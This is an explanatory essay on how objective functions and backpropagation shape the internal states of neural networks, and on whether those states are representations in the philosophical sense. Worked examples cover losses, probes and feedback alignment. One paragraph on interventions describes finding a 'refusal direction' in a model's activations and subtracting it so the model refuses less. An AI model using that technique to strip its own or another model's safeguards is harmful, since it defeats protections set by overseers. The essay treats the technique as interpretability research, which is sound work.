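# How objective functions carry information about the world into neural networks, and whether the result is representation

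## What are an objective function, backpropagation and a representation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose an objective function, which usually measures how badly the network is doing, and a training procedure changes the weights a little at a time to reduce that measure. Backpropagation calculates which way each weight should move. By the end of training, the inner parts of the network respond to inputs in organised ways. In a network that classifies photographs, for example, some parts may respond to edges and others to pieces of objects. Engineers call these patterns of activity representations. Philosophers mostly reserve that word for states that are about something and can be wrong about it, and whether anything inside a neural network qualifies is disputed.

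### Layers, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Units in the input layer hold the data; for a picture, each might hold the brightness of one pixel. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. This function may, for example, give zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold. The last layer holds the answer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activity across them for a given input is the network's internal state.

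The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates training with a network that sorts pictures of faces into male and female. The network has one input unit per pixel and two output units. Its weights start at random values, so its first answers are no better than guesses. Each training picture comes with the correct answer, and the training procedure compares the network's output with that answer and adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the two closer. After many repetitions, the network may also correctly sort faces outside the training set.

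"Closer" needs a definition, and the per-example loss supplies it: a formula that scores one output against one target, such as the square of the difference between them. The objective is the average of that loss over the data. Balduzzi (2015), in *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, writes it as

R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

where θ stands for all the weights together, f_θ(x) for the network's output on input x, y for the target and ℓ for the per-example loss. The E is an average over all the pairs of x and y that the world might produce, each counted as often as it would turn up. Nobody has that full supply, so in practice engineers average over the examples they have collected.

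Gradient descent lowers the objective using the gradient, which measures how fast the objective changes as each weight changes. A toy network with a single weight multiplies its input by that weight. If the weight is 2, the input is 3 and the target is 9, the output is 6 and the squared error is 9. Raising the weight to 2.01 raises the output to 6.03 and lowers the error to about 8.82, so the error falls roughly 18 times as fast as the weight rises. For ever smaller changes in the weight, this ratio approaches exactly 18, so the gradient is −18. Gradient descent moves the weight a small way in the direction that lowers the error. With a step of one hundredth of the gradient, the weight rises to 2.18 and the error drops to about 6.05. The procedure then repeats from the new weight.

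A real network's gradient has one entry per weight, and there may be billions of weights. Computing it by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take far too long. Backpropagation runs the network forward once, keeps the intermediate results, and then works back from the output layer towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each layer contributed to the error. Aalto University's *Training a neural network* compares the result to a coach's advice to someone learning to throw a ball, such as "a bit higher, less force, more to the right". Backpropagation only computes the gradient, and a separate component, the optimizer, uses it to determine how much to change the weights.

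### Where the target comes from

In the faces example, people supplied the answers. Users do the same for spam filters when they mark messages as junk, and their marks serve as targets. Engineers call these targets "labels". Labels take a lot of work to produce because somebody has to make each one.

Much recent training takes its targets from the data itself, which is called self-supervised learning. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word can train on any written sentence, since the target is the word that actually came next. This is a kind of next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes it as a standard way of training large models on internet-scale data, along with hiding patches of an image and having the network fill them in.

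In reinforcement learning, training uses a score instead of right answers. A program that plays a video game, for example, collects points, but no one tells it which moves it should have made. The objective is the expected reward, and training tries to raise it instead of lowering it.

### Bits, tree rings and maps

Information theory measures how much someone learns from seeing an uncertain outcome. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p, measured in bits. Heads from a fair coin has a probability of one half, so its surprise is 1 bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of only 0.15 bits and tails has 3.32. Entropy is the average surprise over many tosses. It is 1 bit for the fair coin and about 0.47 for the bent one, whose results are easier to guess.

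Surprise often does duty as a per-example loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is its surprise at the one that came. A model that gave the actual token a probability of one eighth incurs a loss of 3 bits. (Programmers usually take natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

Suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss that the listener can't see and calls out the result, but misreads the coin one time in ten. The listener has 1 bit of uncertainty before the call and about 0.47 bits after it, so the call carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. This is correlational information. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) defines it similarly, as the correlation between two variables that allows better predictions of one from the other than without it.

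This quantity does not measure truth. If a friend calls out the opposite of the result after every coin toss, every call is false, but each still conveys a full bit, the maximum, because the listener can learn to reverse it. The quantity is also symmetrical. The coin carries as much information about the call as the call does about the coin, although nobody would say that the coin is about the call.

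The same is true of tree rings, where there is no speaker. The number of rings in a trunk carries information about the tree's age. A tree may grow two rings in a year of strange weather, and a forester who counts them will then get its age wrong. The mistake is in the forester's estimate, because the rings don't represent the tree as being any particular age. A map, however, can itself be wrong. If it shows a bridge where there is only a river, it is wrong even if it is the only map of its kind and correlates with nothing. The map's content is what it represents, correctly or incorrectly.

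*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prism glasses, which flip the image entering the eyes. Someone who has just put them on reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. A natural explanation is that the person's visual system misrepresented where the cup was. Measuring information in bits would not reveal this error, because the person's internal states depend on the scene as reliably as they would without the glasses.

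### Two uses of one word

In machine learning, a representation is an internal state that helps later processing. Landau and Keren describe it as an encoding of the data that a model can use to perform some operation, and they regard this loose engineering use as fine for its purpose. An engineer can ask whether one representation makes a task easier than another without deciding what either one is about. Balduzzi complained that researchers "know them when they see them" and proposed a stricter definition, in which a representation is the solution that an optimisation procedure finds.

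Philosophers require a representation to have content, which means it must be about something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent its object. A theory of content then has to explain why a state has one object rather than another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the example of a state that stands for cats, and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. A map-maker and a set of conventions fix what the marks on a map mean, but no one designs the internal states of a neural network in this way.

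Between these poles there is a good deal of middle ground, and Baker and colleagues, a group from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, divide it into three levels:

| What makes an internal state a representation | What it lets in or keeps out |
|---|---|
| It carries information about something | Lets in almost everything: a heart rate represents excitement |
| The information is useful for a goal, in a format that other parts could read, or both | Can keep out the retina's signal, which contains the identity of an object but in too tangled a form |
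| The state actually affects what the system does | Keeps out information that sits in the system and changes nothing |

They decline to rank the levels because they think different research projects need different ones. They also ran an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, asking visitors which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in print. Some used a lower level in print than they had in mind, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and limited to people who had stopped at a poster, but the result fits the suspicion that researchers often mean more by "representation" than the published evidence supports.

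Even people who want a purely informational definition tend to find the bottom level too broad. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* counts only the information about the environment that internal states hold beyond what the sensors hold at that moment. This excludes a camera, whose stored picture carries plenty of information about the scene, because the camera only stores what came in. The definition still leaves no room for a state to be false.

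"Internal state" is the neutral term. It leaves open whether a pattern of activity represents anything in the philosopher's sense.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually find out what information an internal state contains by training a probe, a small model that predicts a given property from the state. To test whether a language model's states contain information about grammatical category, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the internal state at each word, and trains the probe on some of these states to predict the word's category. If the probe then predicts accurately on the rest, the category can be recovered from the states.

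Calling a property decodable means only that a probe can recover it from the network's states, and even that result needs careful interpretation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may be relying on the identity of the word. Most words belong mainly to one category, so the probe would succeed even if the states carried the word's identity and nothing about grammar as such. Very powerful probes have a further problem. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), such a probe in effect measures the correlational information between the state and the property. It would find the identity of an object in the raw signal from a retina. Many researchers therefore limit themselves to linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activities. A linear probe tests the format of the information as well as its presence, so its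 failure does not prove that the information is absent.

No probe can establish whether the network uses the information the probe found. To test that, researchers must intervene by changing an internal state and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Neuroscientists have long done this with animals. One reason to believe that a certain area of a monkey's brain represents the direction of motion is that altering the area's activity alters the monkey's judgements about moving dots.

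The experiment is much easier in a neural network, because researchers can read and change every number in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a common version that uses a model's refusals. The researcher averages the model's internal states over requests it refuses and over matched requests it carries out, then subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the space of possible states. Adding a multiple of it to the state while the model is running can make the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting a multiple can make it less likely.

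Probing and intervention can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. At the image positions containing the objects, a probe on the final layer recovered the count with high accuracy, yet replacing those states had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little about the count, but replacing the states there changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke internal states down into separate features and intervened on the ones that probes relied on most. Many of these features helped the probe but did not affect the model's behaviour, while a smaller set consistently influenced both. These results suggest that a successful probe is a good reason to run an intervention, but is weak evidence on its own that the model uses the information.

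Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found with one model or task may fail with another, and that shifting activations along it can disturb several features at once or produce the expected output through an unintended mechanism. A successful intervention shows that a state influences the network's output, but establishing what the state is about takes further argument.

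### The claim

With these terms in place it is possible to state an idea that turns up often, in one form or another, in discussions of why neural networks work:

1. The objective holds information about the world.
2. Backpropagation delivers that information to the hidden layers.
3. Representations are the result.

Balduzzi comes close to asserting the whole claim. In his scheme, "Nature" samples the data, the objective is an average over those data, backpropagation communicates gradients to each layer, and the layers build representations that together encode knowledge about the task. He calls the scheme provisional, and his essay offers no experiments or theorems to support it. *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015) is a separate source for the idea that information is delivered to the weights. It argues that a deep network can learn complex functions only if some channel carries information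 about the targets back to the weights far from the output.

The strength of the claim depends on what "representation" means in the last line. If training succeeds, the hidden layers must be doing something that helps produce the right output, which is enough for representation in the engineer's sense. The philosopher's sense requires states that can be wrong about the world, and the first two lines don't establish that the network has them, because those lines are only about information.

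## In what sense does an objective contain information about the world?

In the objective R(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], an engineer chooses the per-example loss ℓ, which determines what counts as an error and how much weight each error gets. E averages this loss over pairs of x and y from the world, so the result can depend on facts the engineer doesn't know, such as how often rain follows a red sunset.

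### One bet, three formulas

Suppose the outcome in a given situation is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The network receives the same input every time, so it cannot predict which outcome will occur. Its best output depends on the objective's formula.

If the network outputs a single number q and the loss is squared error, the average loss is 0.6q² + 0.4(10 − q)², or (q − 4)² + 24. This is lowest when q is 4, the mean, even though the outcome is never 4. If the loss is absolute error, the size of the miss without squaring, the average loss for any q between 0 and 10 is 0.6q + 0.4(10 − q), or 4 + 0.2q. This is lowest when q is 0, the median, which is the middle value when the outcomes are lined up in order.

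The network could instead output a probability for each outcome, with the loss being the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the network outputs exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

| Per-example loss | Best output | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4, the mean | 24 |
| Absolute error | 0, the median | 4 |
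| Surprise | 0.6 and 0.4, the whole distribution | 0.971 bits |

If the probabilities swap, so that the bet pays out six times in ten, the best outputs become a mean of 6, a median of 10, and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The formulas haven't changed, so the difference must come from the data. If the original bet pays 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rises to 400 but the median stays at 0. A network trained on absolute error would therefore output the same number for both bets, and nobody could work out the size of the prize from that number.

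Many loss formulas lead to the same prediction. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the average loss is lowest at the mean for every formula of the form φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q), where φ is any bowl-shaped curve and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(q) = q² gives squared error. Under mild conditions, no other formulas have this property. All of them give 4 for the original bet, so the 4 is a fact about the bet, and the formula determines only that training estimates the mean.

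A forecaster who knows more can score worse if the scoring formula doesn't match the quantity she reports. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset and compared two forecasters. One knew the process that generated the asset's values and predicted the true mean each day, and the other predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the constant forecast had the lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), though its squared error was much worse (7.61 against 5.07). The median minimizes expected absolute error, but the informed forecaster reported the mean. If she had reported the median, her absolute error would have been 0.86.

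Absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the true value, did worse still in the same simulation. Smaller forecasts had better expected scores, so the best strategy was to forecast a value barely above zero every day, calm or volatile, a forecast that contains no information about the asset. Absolute percentage error was the most common measure in three of the four surveys of business forecasters that Gneiting collected.

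No suitable formula exists for some facts, such as the variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) attributes this to how averages combine when distributions are mixed. For example, a bet that always pays 0 and a bet that always pays 10 each have a variance of 0, so a loss designed to find the variance would have to be lowest at 0 for both. Its average over a 50-50 mixture of the two bets would then also be lowest at 0, but the mixture has a variance of 25.

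An engineer can overcome this by training two outputs, one towards the mean of y and the other towards the mean of y². For the original bet these are 4 and 40, so the variance is 40 − 4² = 24. The squared-error objective for a single output, (q − 4)² + 24, also contains this number. But its gradient is 2(q − 4), which doesn't include the 24, so gradient descent on a single output can't learn the variance even though the objective contains it.

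### The surprise that no model can remove

Cross-entropy splits into two parts. For the original bet, a model that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has an average surprise of 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.971 bits. This is the entropy of the bet, and no model can do better on average. A model that says 50/50 has an average surprise of exactly 1 bit. The extra 0.029 bits are the divergence, the cost of using the wrong probabilities. A model that gives the losing outcome a probability of 0.9 is much further off, with an average of 1.42 bits and a divergence of about 0.45. In general:

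cross-entropy = entropy + divergence

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) makes the same split for all proper scoring rules, dividing the expected score into entropy and divergence. With squared error, the leftover 24 corresponds to entropy and (q − 4)² to divergence. A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than their true estimate. The idea began in meteorology, where Brier proposed such a rule in 1950.

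The entropy is a property of the data, so training can reduce only the divergence. Engineers rarely know the entropy in advance, so they can't tell from an average loss of 1 bit alone how much is left to learn. A perfect model of a fair coin has that loss, but so does the 50/50 model of the bet, which is wrong.

Most networks receive many different inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that with a strictly proper rule, the objective is lowest only when the model gives the correct distribution of y for practically every x. So a network with unlimited data and enough flexibility would reach the same solution under any strictly proper rule.

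Real networks have limited data and limited capacity, so the choice of scoring rule matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules have different biases on limited data, and that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models training in which more informative predictions are harder to produce, for example because the network has limited capacity. The loss then determines how much training rewards each gain in information, so two networks trained on the same facts with different losses can end up getting different facts right.

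The facts in the average also reflect how people collected the data. If people mostly photograph cows in fields, an objective built from their photographs contains the fact that cows tend to appear with grass, just as it contains facts about horns and hooves. It contains nothing about causes that leave no trace in the data. For example, a hidden spinner or a weighted coin could produce the original bet, and the objective would be the same in either case.

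### Balduzzi's definition of a representation

Balduzzi defines representation directly in terms of the objective. He first defines the meaning of a function's output as the set of inputs that produce it, relative to all possible inputs. For a network that classifies photographs, the meaning of the output "cat" is the set of photographs it labels "cat". This definition adapts a philosophical account of sentences, in which the meaning of "that is blue" is the set of possible situations where it is true.

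Under this definition, an output can't be wrong about its input. If the network outputs "cat" for a photograph of a fox, the photograph is part of the meaning of "cat" for that network. Balduzzi accepts this and says that propositions can be true or false but the outputs of functions can't.

The objective averages over data that Nature supplies, as a player in a game with the predictor. The optimal predictor, whose weights give the best value of the objective, therefore depends on the world. A function represents the optimal predictor if it is a local solution, meaning that no small change to its weights would improve the objective. The objective thus introduces the possibility of error, because a local solution may sort inputs differently from the optimal predictor. The more similarly the two sort their inputs, the more accurate the representation is.

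This standard is more demanding than correlational information because a network can fall short of it. But it is a poor standard of truth about the world. Balduzzi's optimal predictor is only the best that a network of the given design can achieve. If the design only permits straight lines and the data follow a curve, a network could match the optimal predictor perfectly and still be badly wrong about the curve. The targets can also be wrong. If everyone who labelled a collection of mushroom photographs mistook one edible species for a poisonous one, the optimal predictor would repeat the mistake, and a network that did the same would count as perfectly accurate.

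The definition also makes accuracy depend on the formula for error. For the original bet, a network that outputs 0 matches the optimal predictor under absolute error but misses it by 4 under squared error. Neither comparison determines what the 0 is about. And the definition applies to functions, while the philosophical question is usually about a particular internal state. Balduzzi extends the definition to the layers of a network, since each layer's function is locally optimal given the others, but this doesn't determine whether a layer's state for one photograph is about a fox, orange fur or a pointed ear.

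Balduzzi comes closer to an account of content when the model estimates a probability distribution. He allows that the estimate can count as a representation of the distribution the data are drawn from, which lies outside the network. A model that gives 50/50 for the original bet has the odds wrong, and the divergence measures by how much. Even in this case, an engineer decided that the two outputs would stand for the outcomes of the bet. The definition explains how well a function does its job once someone has specified the job, but it barely addresses what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

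### Knowledge in the formula

The formulas for squared error and surprise contain no terms for bets or mushrooms, but engineers can write specific knowledge into a formula. A physics-informed loss, for example, adds a penalty for outputs that break a known physical law.

An engineer might train a network to predict the height of a falling ball from the time t, using only two measurements: 20 metres at the start and 15.1 metres a second later. A straight line through the two points has no error on the data and puts the ball at 17.55 metres after half a second. Now the engineer adds a penalty equal to (h″ + 9.8)², averaged over many moments between the measurements, where h″ is the predicted acceleration in metres per second squared. The straight line has no acceleration, so its penalty is about 96. The only path with neither data error nor penalty is 20 − 4.9t², which puts the ball at 18.775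 metres after half a second. That prediction depends on the strength of gravity, which the network got from the penalty formula.

A formula like this can also be wrong. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same penalty would push the network away from the truth. The mistake would belong to the engineer, who wrote down an equation about falling bodies and applied it in the wrong place.

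Knowledge can enter less openly in contrastive learning. In a common version, an engineer makes two altered copies of each photograph, perhaps by cropping them or changing their colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar internal states while keeping different photographs apart. The choice of alterations tells training which differences to ignore. Changing the colours makes sense if the aim is to recognise dogs, and is a bad idea if the aim is to pick ripe tomatoes. An engineer could equally well describe the altered copies as part of the data, so the line between formula and data is partly a matter of bookkeeping. (Whether such training can recover the hidden causes of the photographs is a separate question.)

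Formulas that look neutral can contain assumptions too. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) interprets the most common losses as methods for finding the most probable model given the data. Squared error, for instance, is the surprise of a target under a bell curve of fixed width centred on the model's output, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. A bell curve is a bad assumption for the original bet, because one centred on 4 is highest at 4 and the bet never pays 4. Rewards that encourage curiosity in reinforcement learning also contain an assumption. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that they usually involve compressing what the agent observes, which only works if its environment isn't completely random.

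### The prior beliefs in a cost function

Isomura and Friston (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Neural Networks to Characterize Their Cost Functions*, turn this kind of observation into a mathematical result. They study model networks in which neural activity and connection strengths both change to lower a single cost function. *Neurons are potential statisticians* explains how to find that function. The researchers start from an equation for how neural activity changes, assume that it describes descent on some cost, and integrate it to recover that cost. Differentiating the cost with respect to the connection strengths then yields Hebbian plasticity, a familiar biological learning rule in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. This suggests that the reconstructed cost is biologically plausible.

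The reconstructed cost has the same form as variational free energy, a quantity from statistics that is never lower than the surprise of the inputs under a model of how hidden causes produce them. Isomura and Friston can therefore match each part of the cost to a part of such a model. The constants in the cost, such as the neurons' firing thresholds, correspond to prior beliefs about how common each hidden cause is.

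How strongly an input indicates a hidden cause depends on the cause's prior probability. Suppose an input is four times as likely when the cause is present as when it is absent. If the cause is present half the time, the probability that it is present given the input is 0.8. If it is present only one time in ten, that probability is about 0.31. A network whose thresholds are set for the first case will infer the cause far too often in the second.

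Isomura and Friston state in the preprint of their paper that the encoding of hidden causes is optimal "when, and only when" the implied beliefs match the process that generates the inputs. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, say the same of a larger class of networks that also act on their surroundings, and add that a mismatch biases both inferences and behaviour. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* reports applying the method to cultured cortical cells from rat embryos, by fitting a model network to their responses and using it to derive the model of the world that the responses implied.

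This is a stronger result than the one about squared error, because here a constant in the formula can be wrong about the world. It is less clear that "belief" is the right word. Isomura and colleagues draw on the complete class theorem from decision theory. It applies to any decision rule for which no alternative does at least as well in every situation and better in some. For any such rule and its cost function, there is some model of the world, with some prior beliefs, under which the rule's decisions are the best possible. By this standard, a great many systems would have beliefs, including some that nobody would say represent anything. The theorem also doesn't specify the form of the model, as Isomura and colleagues acknowledge, and their contribution is to find one for particular classes of network.

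The networks in most AI systems don't fit straightforwardly into those classes, because only their weights change to reduce the objective. The activity of their units normally comes from a single forward pass. The general theorem may still provide some set of beliefs for these networks, but we would need a separate argument to infer those beliefs from the constants in the loss.

### Evolved cost functions

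Training signals may contain more knowledge in brains than anywhere else. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specialised cost functions into the brain. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he describes a more detailed version by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem produces little of use at first and learns throughout life from signals sent by the steering subsystem, which is mostly fixed at birth.

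Reproduction, the criterion evolution selects for, would be useless as a training signal, because an animal that fails to survive can't learn from the failure. In Byrnes's theory, evolution therefore supplies rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. These rewards can differ between species depending on how each one lives. Marblestone suggests that beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and that a chick's reward signals help it learn to follow its parents. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple losses, whereas evolution may have produced complicated ones that differ between brain areas and switch on at different stages of development.

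Marblestone describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how a small innate signal could lead to much more learning. The model begins with a detector for events in which one object sets another moving. The first object is usually a hand, so the learner can use these events as labels for hands, without a built-in concept of a hand. Once it can find hands, it can learn to follow a person's gaze by using an innate face detector and the assumption that people look at what their hands are doing.

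Some rewards seem to depend on concepts that are too new to have evolved. For example, people feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, although our distant ancestors had no use for the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that parts of the brain learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. An innate circuit might make a child flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards their skin. A predictor trained on those flinches can use everything the child has learned, so eventually the word "spider" is enough to activate it. Evolution provides the flinches as a training target, which the child's brain learns to predict using concepts acquired from experience.

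The evidence for this theory is mixed, and Marblestone himself calls it "far from validated in its details". He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the brain's detailed evolved design were there. But the steering subsystem also controls innate reflexes, which could require the same variety of cells even if those cells trained nothing. Fruit flies are better evidence, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of a brain area used for learning associations.

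An objective can also contain information the learner acquired earlier. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times, learning from dopamine signals that depend on how close each note is to the memory. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a general mechanism of this kind, in which an agent chooses its own goals by how much better it expects to do than its current estimate. The agent then has little reason to choose a maze it has just mastered, because it no longer expects to beat its estimate. The formula is short, but what it rewards depends on what the agent has learned so far.

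### Is a loss only a line of code?

An obvious objection is that a loss is a line of code and all the information is in the data. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) describes a loss as encoding a decision-maker's preferences and a model as encoding beliefs about the world. If we flip the sign of a board-game program's reward, for example, the same training will make the program an expert at losing. This small change has a large effect on how the program plays, but it expresses a different preference and adds no fact about the game.

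For the standard losses, the objection is mostly right. The formula for surprise is the same whether the data are French sentences or chess games, so it can't be the source of what a network learns about French or chess. A loss written in fifty characters of code takes up 400 bits, at the usual eight bits per character, which is far less than the text of the internet. The formula does determine which facts about the data affect the loss, and it may include a general assumption, such as a bell-curve distribution.

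The falling ball is a small counterexample, because the strength of gravity appears only in the formula. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger one, in which the reward function was a neural network. In the experiments, a simulated agent started with random weights and learned for a "lifetime" of many episodes in a small grid world, using only the rewards this network produced. The researchers then adjusted the reward network so that later agents would collect more of the task's actual points. Only the reward network carried over from one lifetime to the next.

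One of these worlds contained three objects. Object A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, object B was never worth more than 0, and object C was worth between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. From the start, the trained reward network discouraged agents from visiting B. It encouraged them to try A and C and then keep returning to the better one. In another world the objects were in boxes, and an agent had to pick up a key, itself worth nothing, to open any of them. Agents that learned from the task's own points never opened a box, while agents that learned from the reward network explored almost optimally.

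Zheng and colleagues then reversed the agents' controls, so that left meant right and up meant down, and in a separate test switched the agents to a different learning algorithm. The reward network still worked in both cases. Methods that transferred trained behavior did poorly with the reversed controls, although one of them had done better than the reward network when nothing changed. The reward network seems to have stored facts about the objects and the key separately from the movements needed to reach them. These worlds were tiny and artificial, but they show that an objective can contain specific knowledge that the learner has not yet gotten from its own data.

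A defender of the objection can point out that the reward network also learned those facts from data, in earlier lifetimes. Similarly, evolution shaped its signals over many generations, and the engineer knows about gravity because other people measured it. If "the data" means every contact with the world that anyone or anything has ever had, then all the information does come from data. But the agent that learned to avoid B received information from that earlier experience only through its reward function.

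The data and formula together don't fully determine what a network learns. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) describes four places where engineers can add prior knowledge: the training data, the range of functions the network can compute, the learning algorithm and the final choice among candidate solutions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that some such addition is unavoidable. A network with more weights than training examples can fit those examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the resulting networks give different outputs for other inputs. Since they all fit the data equally well, the paper attributes the choice among them to the network's architecture and built-in symmetries, the optimizer, the size of the starting weights and the moment at which training stops.

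## What does backpropagation tell the hidden layers, and how much?

Information in the objective can change a hidden layer only if it reaches that layer. In most networks, backpropagation carries it there. A network with four weights is small enough to follow this process by hand.

### One training step

Suppose a network predicts rain from sunsets. Its single input is 1 when the evening sky is red. Two hidden units multiply the input by 0.5 and −0.5 and pass on the results unchanged. The output unit multiplies those results by 1 and −1 and adds them, which for a red sky gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns this sum, z, into a 0.731 probability of rain.

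The next day is dry, so the label is 0. The network gave dry weather a probability of 0.269, so the surprise is 1.89 bits.

Backpropagation starts at the output. If the loss is the surprise in natural logarithms, it rises with the sum z at a rate equal to the output minus the label, which is 0.731 here. This is the output error. The first hidden unit has an output weight of 1, so its signal is 0.731 × 1 = 0.731. The second has an output weight of −1, so its signal is −0.731. The gradient for any weight is the signal at the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity coming in through it. With a learning rate of 1, training subtracts the whole gradient:

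| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden unit | 0.5 | 0.731 | −0.231 |
| Input to second hidden unit | −0.5 | −0.731 | 0.231 |
| First hidden unit to output | 1 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| Second hidden unit to output | −1 | −0.366 | −0.634 |

For the same red sky, the network now gives rain a probability of about 0.43, and its surprise at a dry day is 0.80 bits. (A real network would take much smaller steps, because it has to fit many days at once.)

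Facts about the weather enter this calculation only through the input and the label, and the label affects the hidden units only through the output error. If it had rained, the output error would have been −0.269, and the hidden units would have received −0.269 and 0.269. Each hidden unit receives the same output error multiplied by its own output weight, so a unit with an output weight of 0 would receive 0 whether it rained or not. In a deeper network, the signal is also multiplied by the weights of every layer it passes back through and by the slope of each unit's function. A threshold unit that outputs zero has a slope of zero, so it blocks the signal completely.

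Nothing in the signal identifies what it is about. The 0.731 is the rate at which the loss would rise with the unit's activity, and a spam filter with the same weights could produce the same number. A hidden unit can learn to respond to something in particular only because the signals it receives vary with its inputs over many examples.

### Backpropagation as a communication protocol

Balduzzi describes training as a series of queries in which a player submits a set of weights to an oracle. A "black box" oracle returns only the value of the objective at those weights, while a "gray box" oracle returns the gradient, with or without the value.

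Balduzzi describes each layer in backpropagation as a player that chooses its own weights. In the query phase, an example passes forward through the layers to the loss. In the response phase, gradients travel back along a second set of connections, and the chain rule guarantees that each layer gets the gradient for its own weights. Balduzzi calls a protocol a "grammar" if its responses contain enough information about gradients for the players to reach a local optimum together.

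In the rain example, a black box would return 1.89 bits. The player couldn't tell from that number which weights to change, and could find out only by nudging each one in turn, the slow method that backpropagation avoids.

The gradient still contains no more information about the weather than the score does. Anyone who knows the weights, the input and the loss formula can work out the label from the score, because rain would have given a score of 0.45 bits and a dry day gives 1.89. Backpropagation uses the label to calculate how each weight affects the score, which makes that information usable.

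That calculation requires a known formula relating the network's output to its score. When a person rates an answer or a game returns points, the learner has no formula to differentiate, so it has to estimate from the scores which changes would help. It could send the same score to every unit and look for correlations between the score and each unit's activity. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) explains that this method slows down as networks grow, because the estimate of any one unit's contribution becomes noisier when more units affect the score.

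### Random feedback

Backpropagation sends the output error back by multiplying it by the same weights that carried activity forward, so the backward connections need an exact copy of the forward weights. Neuroscientists find this requirement hard to reconcile with the brain. Lillicrap and colleagues tested whether the copy was necessary by replacing it with fixed random weights, a method they called feedback alignment.

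They first trained a small linear network in four ways. Adjusting only the output weights hardly reduced the loss. A form of reinforcement learning that sent every unit the same reward reduced it slowly. Backpropagation and feedback alignment both drove it towards zero equally quickly. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, backpropagation had an average error of 2.4% over 20 runs and feedback alignment had 2.1%.

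Random feedback works if it pushes the hidden units in roughly the same direction as backpropagation would, meaning within 90 degrees on average. At the start of training the angle was about 90 degrees, so the random signals were useless. The angle soon shrank, though never to zero. Because the feedback weights were fixed, the forward weights must have changed to reduce it.

A network with one unit per layer shows how this can happen. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) used such a network to explain the effect. Suppose the input and the target are both 1, the hidden weight is 0, the output weight is −0.5 and the feedback weight is fixed at 1. The output is 0, too low by 1. Backpropagation would multiply this error by −0.5 and lower the hidden weight. Feedback alignment multiplies it by 1 and raises the hidden weight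 instead, to 0.5 at a learning rate of one half. The output drops to −0.25, further from the target.

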